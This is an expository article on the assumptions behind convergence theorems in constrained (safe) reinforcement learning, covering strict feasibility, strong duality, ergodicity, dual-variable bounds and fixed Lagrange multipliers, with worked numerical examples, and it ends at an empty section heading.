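# Strong assumptions in safe reinforcement learning theory: how they are justified and when the justification fails

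## Constrained reinforcement learning and what its convergence theorems say

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must also meet. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that should carry as much traffic as it can while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) also mentions robotics, driving, healthcare, and the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want helpful answers subject to a limit on harmful ones.

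Much of the theory in this field consists of convergence theorems, each of which rests on a list of assumptions. Theorem 1 of *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) is an example. It concerns an algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights on several rewards while the agent acts. The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the agent's average reward over a short stretch is an unbiased estimate of the long-run value of its current behaviour. The paper calls these assumptions "customary", but says a few lines later that the sampling assumption "might not hold in practice". Under these assumptions, if the algorithm runs forever, the agent's behaviour meets every requirement on average over time, with probability one, and its main reward falls short of the best achievable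 by at most an amount proportional to the algorithm's step size.

### The constrained decision problem

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

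A value function V(π) condenses everything a policy will ever earn into one number. There are two common ways to do this:

- discounted: V(π) = E( r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ), with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1;
- average-reward: V(π) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) E( r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T,a_T) ).

With a discount factor γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts for about half as much as one received now, and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 100 steps. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, point out that discounting gives the early steps the most weight, so the starting state matters, whereas an average over all time depends on the behaviour into which the agent finally settles. Discounted reward approaches average reward as γ tends to 1, but the error bounds in discounted theorems typically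 grow as a power of the effective horizon, so they diverge in that limit. A discounted theorem therefore does not automatically carry over to the average-reward problem. The specimen theorem is about average reward, while many related theorems, including that of Lu and colleagues, use discounting.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has several reward functions, r₀ to r_m, and hence several value functions. The problem is to

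maximise V₀(π) subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for i = 1, …, m,

where c_i is the level that requirement i sets. A ceiling on a cost fits the same form after a change of sign. The requirement applies to an expected total or a long-run average, so a policy may fall below the level for a while and still satisfy it. Wachi and colleagues review seven formulations, some of which demand safety at every single step with probability one. They attribute the popularity of the cumulative form partly to its having the same mathematical shape as the objective, which lets one simply add the two together.

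Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a small example in which an agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it may stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The best policy flips a fair coin between the two permitted actions in every state. The agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place, so the best constrained value P⋆ is 1/3. No deterministic policy meets both constraints, because it would always go from R₀ to the same place and never visit the other. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, but a CMDP often doesn't, which causes much of the difficulty.

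### The Lagrangian and one round of a primal-dual method

The standard way to attack a CMDP is to fold the constraints into the reward. Give each constraint a weight λ_i ≥ 0, its dual variable (or Lagrange multiplier), and form the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ λ_i (V_i(π) − c_i),

which is the objective plus the weighted surplus or shortfall on each constraint. For fixed weights this is the value of a single combined reward, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The dual function d(λ) is the largest value that the Lagrangian takes over all policies. It never lies below P⋆. The best policy that meets the constraints has no shortfall anywhere, so its Lagrangian is at least P⋆, and the maximum can only be higher.

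In the three-place example, the dual function d is 0.50 when both weights are 0, because the agent can spend at most half its time in R₀. It falls to 0.42 when both weights are 0.5 and to 0.33 when both are 1, then rises to 0.67 when both are 2. Its minimum, 1/3, equals the best constrained value, P⋆. This equality is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

CMDPs have this property even though V_i is not a concave function of the policy and duality arguments usually need concavity. This is because a CMDP can be rewritten as a linear program, and linear programs have no duality gap. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) represents the policy by its occupation measure, the weighted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The objective, the constraints and the equations that determine which occupation measures are possible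 are all linear in this measure. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states strong duality for discounted CMDPs under strict feasibility, the condition that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin.

Strong duality motivates an algorithm that searches for the weights that minimise d while improving the policy. A primal-dual method alternates between these two tasks. One round goes like this.

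1. Take the current weights λ and form the combined reward r₀ + Σ λ_i (r_i − c_i).
2. Improve the policy for that reward. In the specimen theorem the agent uses a policy that maximises the Lagrangian exactly; other methods take a single gradient step.
3. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps and record the average of each r_i.
4. Replace each λ_i by max(0, λ_i − η (observed average − c_i)), where η is the step size.

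Suppose the requirement for R₁ is 0.33, η is 0.5 and λ₁ starts at 0.90. The agent spends five of its first ten steps in R₀, two in R₁ and three in R₂. Its share in R₁ is 0.20, which is 0.13 short, so λ₁ rises by 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065 to 0.965. If λ₂ also started at 0.90, its shortfall of 0.03 raises it to 0.915. A second round with the same visits raises λ₁ to 1.03. Time in R₁ is now worth more than time in R₀, and the best policy under the new weights is to stay in R₁ permanently. After ten steps there, the observed share is 1 and λ₁ drops by 0.335 to about 0.70. λ₂ has by then risen above 1, so the agent moves to R₂. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues find the same switching when they run the example. None of these policies solves the problem by itself, but over time the agent's share in each region averages one third.

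The step size η also determines how strong the theorem's conclusion is, because the main reward may fall short of P⋆ by up to ηB²/2, where B bounds the distance between the rewards and their required levels. In the example, η = 0.5 allows a shortfall of about 0.14 out of 0.33, taking B as a bound on the two distances together, as the proof does. Reducing η to 0.05 lowers this to 0.014, but the weights then react ten times more slowly.

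*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods of this type as the most common approach to CMDPs, and *CSPO* (2026) traces PPO-Lagrangian, a popular practical algorithm, back to the same update. However, in the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, PPO-Lagrangian and several others with multiple public implementations have no entry for a guarantee of either optimality or safety, while the primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues has both guarantees but no listed implementation. The table has exceptions, but it suggests that theorems often apply to a related algorithm rather than the one people run.

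These theorems also differ in which policies they cover. Ding and colleagues show that the gap to the best value and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Both quantities are averages over all the policies produced during training. As Lu and colleagues explain, deploying such a result requires storing every intermediate policy and drawing one at random, and the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy alone, but it is harder to prove, and the proofs have tended to need more assumptions.

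### Chains that settle down

Under a fixed policy, the agent moves between states as a Markov chain, with a fixed probability for each transition. Average-reward theorems depend on how this chain behaves in the long run, and two states are enough to show the possibilities. Suppose the agent is either inside a monitored area or outside it. At each step, it leaves with probability 0.2 if it is inside and enters with probability 0.1 if it is outside.

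Over a long run, the agent must leave as often as it enters. If x is its share of time inside, then 0.2x = 0.1(1 − x), which gives x = 1/3. The long-run shares of time inside and outside, (1/3, 2/3), are the chain's stationary distribution. If the agent's position at one step follows this distribution, its position at the next step does too. The distribution does not depend on where the agent started.

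This chain is ergodic. It can get from each state to the other, and it is not locked in a cycle. Changing the two probabilities breaks these properties one at a time:

| Probability of leaving | Probability of entering | Long-run behaviour | Type of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | a third of the time inside, from any start | ergodic |
| 0 | 0.1 | ends up inside for good, from any start | unichain, not ergodic |
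| 1 | 1 | alternates for ever; half the time inside, but the position never becomes random | unichain with a cycle |
| 0 | 0 | stays wherever it began | two separate recurrent sets |

A recurrent set is a group of states that the chain, once in it, never leaves and keeps revisiting. A unichain has exactly one recurrent set, possibly together with other states that it leaves for good, so it has a single stationary distribution. The chain in the last row has no unique stationary distribution, because the share of time inside is 1 or 0 depending on the start. This is a problem for anyone who improves a policy in small steps. If the probability of entering rises from 0 to 0.001, an agent that starts outside will, in the long run, spend all of its time inside instead of none. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, note that the average reward can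 jump in this way when a chain may have several recurrent sets.

So far these terms have described a chain, meaning an environment together with one policy. Papers also apply them to the environment alone, but with different definitions. Arda and Eryilmaz assume that under every policy the chain can reach every state from every other and has no cycle. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, quote a textbook definition of an ergodic MDP that requires only a single recurrent set under every deterministic policy. Lee and Ryu call this condition unichain. Wachi and colleagues use "ergodicity" for the still weaker condition that from any state, the agent can reach any other by following a suitable policy. The three-place example satisfies this weakest condition, since R₁ and R₂ are always two moves apart. It fails the other two because a policy of staying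 put in R₁ and in R₂ creates two recurrent sets. When a paper assumes ergodicity, readers therefore need to check which definition its proof uses.

### What the assumptions are about

These theorems rely on three kinds of conditions. Modelling assumptions, such as ergodicity and strict feasibility, restrict the environment. Strict feasibility belongs here because whether a policy can meet the requirements with a margin to spare depends on how the environment works, as well as on where the designer has set those requirements. Algorithmic assumptions restrict what the learner does or can compute. For example, Ding and colleagues discuss an earlier dual method by Paternain and others whose convergence proof assumes access to "a nonconvex optimization oracle", a subroutine that solves a hard optimisation problem outright. Regularity conditions, such as bounded rewards or the smoothness of some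 function, keep the quantities in the proof from being too large or changing too abruptly.

Sorting conditions in this way helps because the remedies differ. The designer usually writes the reward function and can clip it if it is unbounded. Meeting an algorithmic assumption takes computing time, or the proof can be extended to allow for approximate answers. A false modelling assumption is harder to deal with. No change to the code will make the environment ergodic, so one has to find a different theorem or use the algorithm in a different environment.

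The labels that papers give their assumptions are not a reliable guide to how strong those assumptions are. Arda and Eryilmaz call ergodicity "a standard regularity condition", although it is a strong assumption about the environment under every possible policy. Chen and colleagues announce convergence "under mild regularity conditions" and specify those conditions only later. The specimen theorem also assumes, in its opening line, that the agent follows a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current weights. This assumption about the algorithm is quite demanding outside small examples, but it is not among the theorem's three numbered assumptions.

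Some conditions do not fit neatly into one class. Unbiased sampling depends both on whether the chain settles down and on how the learner collects its data. The coverage assumption behind many last-iterate theorems, which requires that the agent have some chance of starting in every state, is also hard to classify. Arda and Eryilmaz describe discounted analyses as working with a "freely chosen" starting distribution of this kind. This is reasonable for a simulator that can be reset at will, because the experimenter can provide coverage when setting up training. The experimenter cannot freely choose where a physical robot starts, so for a robot coverage is an assumption about the world. Lu and colleagues, who call coverage impractical, seem to have such cases in mind.

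### If A, then B

A convergence theorem guarantees its conclusion for every environment and every run of the algorithm that satisfy its assumptions, but it guarantees nothing beyond that conclusion. The specimen theorem, for instance, is about limits. It does not give a number of steps after which the requirements will be met, so even an agent that satisfies every assumption may violate the requirements for a long time first.

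When A is false, the theorem does not apply, and B may either fail or hold for some other reason. Baumann and colleagues give an example of the second case. They prove that certain kinds of chain make a single agent's long-run average reward equal to the average over many agents, but note that these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. If every reward in the environment is the same constant, the two averages are equal for any chain. Proofs often assume more than they need to, because an author chooses a condition that makes some step work, and the result might be provable without that step.

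Several last-iterate theorems relied on the coverage assumption, which later proved unnecessary for some methods. One of these theorems, a 2022 result by Ying and others, requires work that grows like 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks (ignoring logarithmic factors), so halving the error takes about four times the work. Lu and colleagues proved the same rate without coverage for a method that also solves a policy problem almost to completion between updates of the weights. For a simpler method, with one policy step per round after a careful start, they proved a rate of 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about eleven times the work. The 2022 theorem therefore did not show that such methods fail without coverage, but it also did not apply to a robot that cannot start everywhere.

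A counterexample to B would be an environment in which assumption A fails and the algorithm does not do what the theorem concludes. Establishing B without A requires a new proof from weaker assumptions, such as the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give in an appendix for the sampling assumption they had doubts about. Without a counterexample or a new proof, a user whose environment violates A has only experiments as evidence about B.

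## Assuming that a strictly safe policy exists

Convergence theorems for primal-dual methods usually assume strict feasibility, meaning that there is a policy π† and a margin C > 0 such that V_i(π†) − c_i ≥ C for every requirement i. The policy π† may be very poor at the main task. For example, a policy that keeps a delivery robot in its dock could serve as π† if no requirement concerns deliveries. Proofs use the assumption to help establish strong duality and, more importantly, to bound the dual variables from above.

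Many later papers take their strong duality result from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). Practitioners were already using primal-dual methods, but without a zero duality gap there is no bound on how far the minimum of the dual function d(λ) lies above the best constrained value P⋆. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that the gap is zero for discounted problems if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that a strictly safe policy exists.

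### Averaging policies and averaging frequencies

The duality gap is usually zero in convex problems. In a convex maximisation problem, the objective is concave and the point halfway between any two permitted points is also permitted. CMDPs are not convex in the policy.

Suppose a robot chooses between a left and a right corridor, then either opens the door at the end or leaves it shut. It earns 1 if it gets through. Policy A always goes left and would open only the left door. Policy B always goes right and would open only the right door. Each earns 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that picks a corridor at random and opens the door half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. If a policy must earn at least 0.9, A and B are both acceptable but their average isn't. Ding and colleagues use a small CMDP of their own to prove that the objective can be nonconcave and the set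 of acceptable policies can be nonconvex.

The averaged policy does badly because it gives what A would do in the right corridor as much weight as what B does there, although A never goes there. Averaging the occupation measures avoids this. A's door decisions are all "left door, open" and B's are all "right door, open", so the average contains half of each and no decisions to leave a door shut. Dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state turns the average back into a policy. In the left corridor this gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the robot always opens the door. It picks a corridor at random, gets through every time and earns 1, which is the average of what A and B earn.

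The same thing works in any CMDP. Paternain and colleagues define the occupation measure of a policy as

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

and (1−γ)V_i(π) is then the sum of r_i(s,a)ρ(s,a) over all states and actions (an integral if these are continuous). This is linear in ρ. They also use a 1988 result by Borkar that the set of all occupation measures that policies can produce is convex. Any blend of two such measures therefore belongs to some policy, and the values of that policy are the same blend of the original values.

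### Where the proof uses the margin

Let P(ξ) be the best main reward when the required levels are c_i + ξ_i instead of c_i, so that P(0) = P⋆. If no policy can meet the new levels, P(ξ) is minus infinity. Blending the occupation measures of the best policies for two sets of levels gives a measure that meets the blended levels and earns the blended main reward. The best reward at the blended levels is therefore at least as high, so P is concave. The proof ends with a standard result, which the paper attributes to Fenchel and Moreau, that the duality gap is zero if P is concave and strict feasibility holds.

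The multiplier λ_i can be read as how much main reward the agent gives up per unit increase in requirement i. The vector λ⋆ is the downward slope of a line (or plane) that touches P at ξ = 0 and lies on or above it everywhere else. A concave function has such a line at every interior point of the region where it is finite. Strict feasibility puts ξ = 0 in the interior, because all the requirements can rise by C and still be met. Without that margin, ξ = 0 may be on the edge of the region, where P can be infinitely steep.

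This can happen when actions are continuous. Suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a main reward of a, and has a constraint reward of −a² that must be at least 0. Only a = 0 meets the requirement, so P⋆ = 0. The Lagrangian is a − λa². For λ of at least 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2λ) and the dual function d is 1/(4λ). Raising λ from 10 to 100 lowers the speed from 0.05 to 0.005 and d from 0.025 to 0.0025. The dual function approaches P⋆ as λ grows, but no finite λ attains it. Because the agent still moves at every finite λ, violating the constraint, a primal-dual method would keep raising λ forever.

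### The reviewers' objection

In the public NeurIPS reviews of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Reviewer 1 objected to this condition. The reviewer pointed out that Slater's condition is usually defined for convex constraints, whereas the paper stresses that its constraints are not convex. The reviewer added that under the common definition the duality gap is zero whenever the condition holds, "which is precisely what the theorem claims to prove". The reviewer also had little sense of which reward functions would satisfy the condition and thought working this out would have been a more interesting contribution.

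In a reply that NeurIPS also published, the authors explained that they meant only that some policy, not necessarily an optimal one, exceeds every requirement. They were not assuming that the constraints are convex. Since the problem isn't convex, the textbook theorem that turns a strictly feasible point into a zero gap does not apply, and their proof has to supply the missing step. Reviewer 1 accepted that the result is non-trivial. But in the final comments on NeurIPS's page, the reviewer still called the assumption "strong", because a user is presumably free to set the required levels anywhere. (The same reviewer found the paper too optimistic about neural-network policies, which is a separate assumption.)

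The charge of circularity arose because "Slater's condition" can mean either just the existence of a strictly feasible point or the whole convex setting in which people normally use it. A one-sentence definition would have settled the matter, but the paper's main text doesn't include one, although the authors did add the numerical example that another reviewer had asked for. The theorem was also less new than the reviews suggest. Reviewer 2 could find no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned the duality gap, but Ding and colleagues call the result standard and cite a 1999 textbook by Altman alongside the paper.

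The complaint about freely chosen levels is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example of an agent moving among three places, requiring a third of the time in R₁ and a third in R₂ leaves some room. An agent that spends 40% of its time in each exceeds both requirements by about 6.7 percentage points. If the designer asks for 60% in each, no policy can meet both requirements. The assumption is more demanding when there are several requirements, because a single policy has to exceed all of them at once. For example, an agent that always stays in R₁ exceeds the first requirement by a wide margin but fails the second completely.

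An absolute prohibition violates the assumption in every environment. If a cost can never be negative and the designer sets its ceiling at zero, even a perfectly safe policy only meets the ceiling, which leaves no margin. Paternain and colleagues avoid this in their experiment, where an agent can reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. They require the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, so a policy that always takes the safe bridge has a margin of one percentage point. A designer who wants 100% must either tolerate a small rate of violations or find a theorem that doesn't require a margin.

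Later authors mostly treat the assumption as harmless. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that it "merely asks for the existence of a feasible policy", omitting the word "strictly". Ding and colleagues call it "mild in practice" because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. That seems right for a robot that can stand still or a car that can drive slowly, but it is less convincing when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet, or when the designer has set the requirements near the limit of what is possible.

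### How a small margin raises the dual variables

Existence alone says nothing about the size of C, yet the size affects how large the dual variables may become. The bound takes three lines:

P⋆ = d(λ⋆), by strong duality;

d(λ⋆) ≥ V₀(π†) + Σ λ⋆_i (V_i(π†) − c_i), because d is a maximum over all policies and π† is one of them;

Every surplus V_i(π†) − c_i is at least C and no weight λ⋆_i is negative, so V₀(π†) + Σ λ⋆_i (V_i(π†) − c_i) ≥ V₀(π†) + C Σ λ⋆_i.

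Rearranging gives

‖λ⋆‖₁ = Σ λ⋆_i ≤ (P⋆ − V₀(π†)) / C.

Ding and colleagues prove this for one constraint. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) derives it for several constraints, for an agent that acts in episodes of fixed length.

The bound can be exact. Suppose an agent has two actions and one requirement. The fast action earns 1 and falls short of the requirement by C. The cautious action earns 0 and exceeds it by C. The best policy that meets the requirement uses each action half the time, so P⋆ = 0.5. The policy π† that always takes the cautious action has V₀(π†) = 0 and margin C, so the bound is 0.5/C. The optimal dual variable λ has to make the two actions equally attractive, so 1 − λC = λC, which gives λ = 0.5/C, the same value as the bound.

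| Margin C | Bound on λ⋆ | Rounds needed to raise λ from 0 to λ⋆, with step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000,000 |

As long as λ is below λ⋆, the agent prefers the fast action at every step, so it always violates the constraint. The violation is small, so each round raises λ by only 0.5C. A margin ten times smaller makes λ⋆ ten times higher and each increase in λ ten times smaller, so reaching λ⋆ takes a hundred times as many rounds. The shortfalls in the three rows add up to 10, 100 and 1,000 over the rounds. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same dependence. It limits the number of rounds to ‖λ₀ − λ⋆‖²/(2ηε) for a starting weight λ₀, step size η and accuracy ε.

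These figures depend on the units of the constraint reward. If the designer multiplies r₁ and c₁ by 10, C becomes ten times larger and λ⋆ ten times smaller. In the two-action example, this rescaling would solve the problem. But if another action can miss the requirement by a large amount, rescaling also multiplies that amount by 10, and the error term ηB²/2 in the theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues grows with the square of that amount. The important quantity is the size of the margin relative to the whole range of the constraint reward.

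A small margin also does not necessarily mean a large λ⋆. In the three-place example, take a policy that spends a share x < 1/3 of its time in R₀ and splits the rest evenly. It loses 1/3 − x of the main reward and gains a margin of half that amount, so the bound is 2 however close x is to 1/3. The optimal weights are 1 and 1, so their sum equals the bound. Since the bound holds for every strictly feasible policy, one can use the policy with the lowest ratio of reward lost to margin gained. The dual variables have to be large only if every strictly feasible policy loses a lot of reward relative to its margin, as in the last row of the table.

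### Finite problems without a margin

When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupation measures form a polytope and the CMDP is a linear programme. Müller and colleagues remark that strong duality then holds as long as some policy satisfies the constraints, even if none satisfies them strictly. They add that the bound on λ⋆ still requires a strictly feasible policy.

An example with two actions confirms both remarks. Suppose the safe action earns 0 and meets the requirement exactly, while the unsafe action earns 1 and misses it by 1. If p is the probability of the safe action, only p = 1 is acceptable, so P⋆ = 0. The Lagrangian is (1 − p)(1 − λ), so d(λ) is 1 − λ for λ < 1 and 0 for λ ≥ 1. The smallest value of d equals P⋆, so there is no gap. But every λ ≥ 1 is optimal, so the set of optimal weights has no upper bound. This differs from the earlier speed example,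 which had no optimal weight.

For finite problems, the theorem most closely associated with strict feasibility holds without it. Proofs that must bound the dual variables still need the margin, and these include most proofs that derive a convergence rate this way.

### Knowing the margin

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues requires a margin C to exist, but the learner does not need to know its size. The update rule only keeps the weights from going below zero and does not use C. Other algorithms use the margin explicitly, so the learner must know how big it is.

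Ding and colleagues project the dual variable onto the interval from 0 to 2/((1−γ)C), resetting it to the nearest endpoint whenever an update takes it outside. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ) and the bound on λ⋆ is at most 1/((1−γ)C). The interval is twice that long because they need the extra length to derive a bound on the violation alone from a bound on the reward gap and the weighted violation together.

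In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers of the 2020 conference version, which NeurIPS published, they argued that the projection does not affect the guarantee on constraint violation because λ⋆ lies inside the interval, and that such projections are common in convex optimisation and earlier work on CMDPs. This is a good answer if the C in the formula is no larger than the true margin. Suppose that in the two-action example the true margin is 0.01, so that λ⋆ is 50, but the designer believes the margin is 0.1. Values in that example lie between 0 and 1, so the interval is from 0 to 20. At λ = 20 the fast action is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the cautious one 0.2, so λ stays at 20 and the agent keeps choosing the fast action, violating the constraint indefinitely.

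Underestimating the margin is safer than overestimating it, but slower. Ding and colleagues prove that the average violation after T rounds is at most (2/C + 4C)/((1−γ)²√T), where C is the margin. When C is small, using a value ten times smaller makes the bound about ten times larger, so it takes about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

Müller and colleagues assume that the learner has a strictly feasible policy and knows its margin, or at least a lower bound on it. They acknowledge that this is stronger than assuming such a policy exists, but consider it realistic in many applications, such as a racing car that may be arbitrarily slow as long as it stays on the track. Their agent does not know the environment and plans with an estimated model. If the estimate is poor, the safe policy might appear to have no margin, and the dual variables could then grow without limit.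 The agent therefore starts by running only the safe policy until that policy keeps a fixed fraction of its margin in every later estimate. This takes a number of episodes that grows roughly as 1/C² when C is small.

Knowing a strictly safe policy in advance makes a stronger guarantee possible. Most results for Lagrangian methods let episodes that stay well within the limit offset episodes that exceed it, so an agent can satisfy them while swinging back and forth across the limit. Müller and colleagues add up only the violations. Over K episodes, the number that violate a requirement by more than a given amount grows only like √K, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether this is possible without the known policy, so for now the designer has to supply one. This is easy for a car that can crawl around the track, but for a new problem with several competing requirements, finding such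 a policy may be a large part of the work.

An algorithm can also require knowledge of the margin when its theorem does not list this as an assumption. Müller and colleagues review an algorithm by Efroni and others (2020) whose theorem assumes only that a strictly feasible policy exists. However, its step size contains the ratio (P⋆ − V₀(π†))/C, which is the bound on λ⋆, so anyone who uses the theorem's step size has to know or guess that ratio.

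### When the model itself is uncertain

All of this assumes a single environment with fixed transition probabilities, even if the learner doesn't know them. Designers who expect the real environment to differ from the simulator often want the policy to meet its requirements in the worst case over a set of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail in this setting.

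Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns a main reward of 1 for each step in s₀ and a constraint reward of 1 for each step in s₁. In s₀, one action stays put and the other tries to move to s₁, from which the agent always returns. The attempt succeeds with an unknown probability, say between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case is a high success probability for the main reward but a low one for the constraint. Each policy therefore has two relevant occupation measures, one for each worst case, and the averaging argument fails because it blends only one measure per policy.

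The paper works the example with a required level of 1, which no policy can reach, since the highest worst-case constraint value is 2/9 with a discount factor of 0.5. A level of 0.1 is achievable and still produces a duality gap. By the paper's formulas, the best policy then attempts the move with probability 0.42 and has a worst-case main value of about 1.727, while the minimum of the dual function is about 1.755, so the gap is about 0.027. This gap exists even though a strictly feasible policy does too, since always attempting the move exceeds the requirement by 0.12. The bound on λ⋆ also fails, because the first line of its derivation relies on strong duality. The bound is 2.23, but the weight that minimises the dual function is 2.45.

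An agent can achieve 1.755 by choosing at random, once before it starts, whether to always attempt the move (probability 0.45) or never attempt it (probability 0.55). In an ordinary CMDP, some policy that randomises afresh at each step would do equally well, but here none does. This fits a result by Zhang and others (2024), who, as Ma and colleagues report, proved strong duality in the robust setting for a different space of policies.

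Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual method can still find the best policy when the duality gap is positive, but the usual reason for expecting it to no longer holds. An earlier robust primal-dual method by Wang and others (2022) simply assumed strong duality. Ma and colleagues' algorithm has no dual variables. When the current policy violates a requirement, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it works on the main reward, and it keeps a record of the best acceptable policy so far. In place of strong duality, their convergence theorem assumes that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum probability, under every policy and even in the worst-case environment. They suggest ensuring this with random starting states, which raises the same difficulty for physical robots as the coverage assumption.

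## Holding the dual variables fixed

If a strictly safe policy exists, the dual variables have a finite optimal value λ⋆, and the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ⋆ is P⋆, the best value achievable under the constraints. This suggests the shortcut of finding λ⋆, fixing λ at that value, and training the agent on the combined reward alone.

The shortcut is attractive because an agent with a constant λ faces an ordinary MDP. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any method for unconstrained problems can then maximise the Lagrangian. Convergence proofs for these methods typically show that each update improves the policy or brings its value closer to the best one. That comparison requires the reward function to stay the same across the update, so λ must be constant. If the algorithm also learns λ, it must solve a saddle-point problem, in which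 the policy update raises the Lagrangian while the λ update lowers it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that this approach is prone to numerical instability.

Authors hold λ fixed in three different ways:

- for good, at a value that the designer chooses or at λ⋆ itself;
- during an inner loop, which the proof assumes the algorithm solves to optimality before λ changes;
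- only in the analysis, while the algorithm that people run keeps changing λ.

### Fixing λ for good

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe fixed weights as the most common approach to constrained reinforcement learning. One of their examples is DeepMimic, a 2018 method by Peng and others for teaching physical skills to simulated characters. The designer has to choose the weights by hand, which can take many training runs because good weights depend on transition probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know. A more basic problem is that in some environments no choice of weights is enough.

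Their example is the earlier three-place problem, which they call the monitoring problem. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and can spend at most half in R₀. Apart from a constant, the combined reward is 1 for a step in R₀, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂. The table covers every case with λ₁ ≥ λ₂, and the remaining cases are mirror images.

| Weights | Best policy for the combined reward | Why this does not solve the problem |
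|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | alternate between R₀ and R₁ | no time in R₂ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | return to R₀ every other step, with either region in between | R₁ and R₂ share half the time, so one of them gets at most a quarter |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ < 1 | any policy that avoids R₂ | no time in R₂ |
| λ₁ > 1, λ₁ > λ₂ | stay in R₁ | no time in R₂ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | stay in R₁ or stay in R₂ | no time in R₀, so no main reward |
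| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | every policy | nothing separates the right policy from the others |

With the optimal weights (1, 1), each state gives a reward of 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so every policy achieves exactly 1/3. This is the correct value of P⋆, but it doesn't determine which policy to follow. The policy that flips a fair coin in every state maximises the Lagrangian and solves the constrained problem, but staying in R₁ forever also maximises the Lagrangian and never visits R₂.

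Strong duality guarantees only one direction. For an optimal policy π⋆ of the constrained problem,

P⋆ = d(λ⋆) ≥ L(π⋆, λ⋆) ≥ V₀(π⋆) = P⋆.

The first inequality holds because d is a maximum over all policies, and the second because no weight or surplus is negative. All the terms are therefore equal, so π⋆ maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆. The converse fails because other policies may reach the same maximum while violating a constraint, if their extra main reward exactly offsets the violation weighted by λ⋆.

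A common way to break ties is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting randomly. This works in the monitoring problem. Each state offers two actions, so the most random policy flips a fair coin in every state, and that policy is optimal. But this depends on the two requirements being equal. Suppose the agent must instead spend 0.4 of its time in R₁ and 0.2 in R₂. It can meet both requirements and still spend 0.4 in R₀, for example by flipping a fair coin in R₀ and R₁ and always leaving R₂. The optimal weights are still (1, 1), because each state then gives a reward of 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4 and every policy ties again. The bonus still selects the fair coin in every state, so the agent spends a third of its time in R₁ and misses the first requirement by almost seven percentage points.

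### Why ties are the normal case

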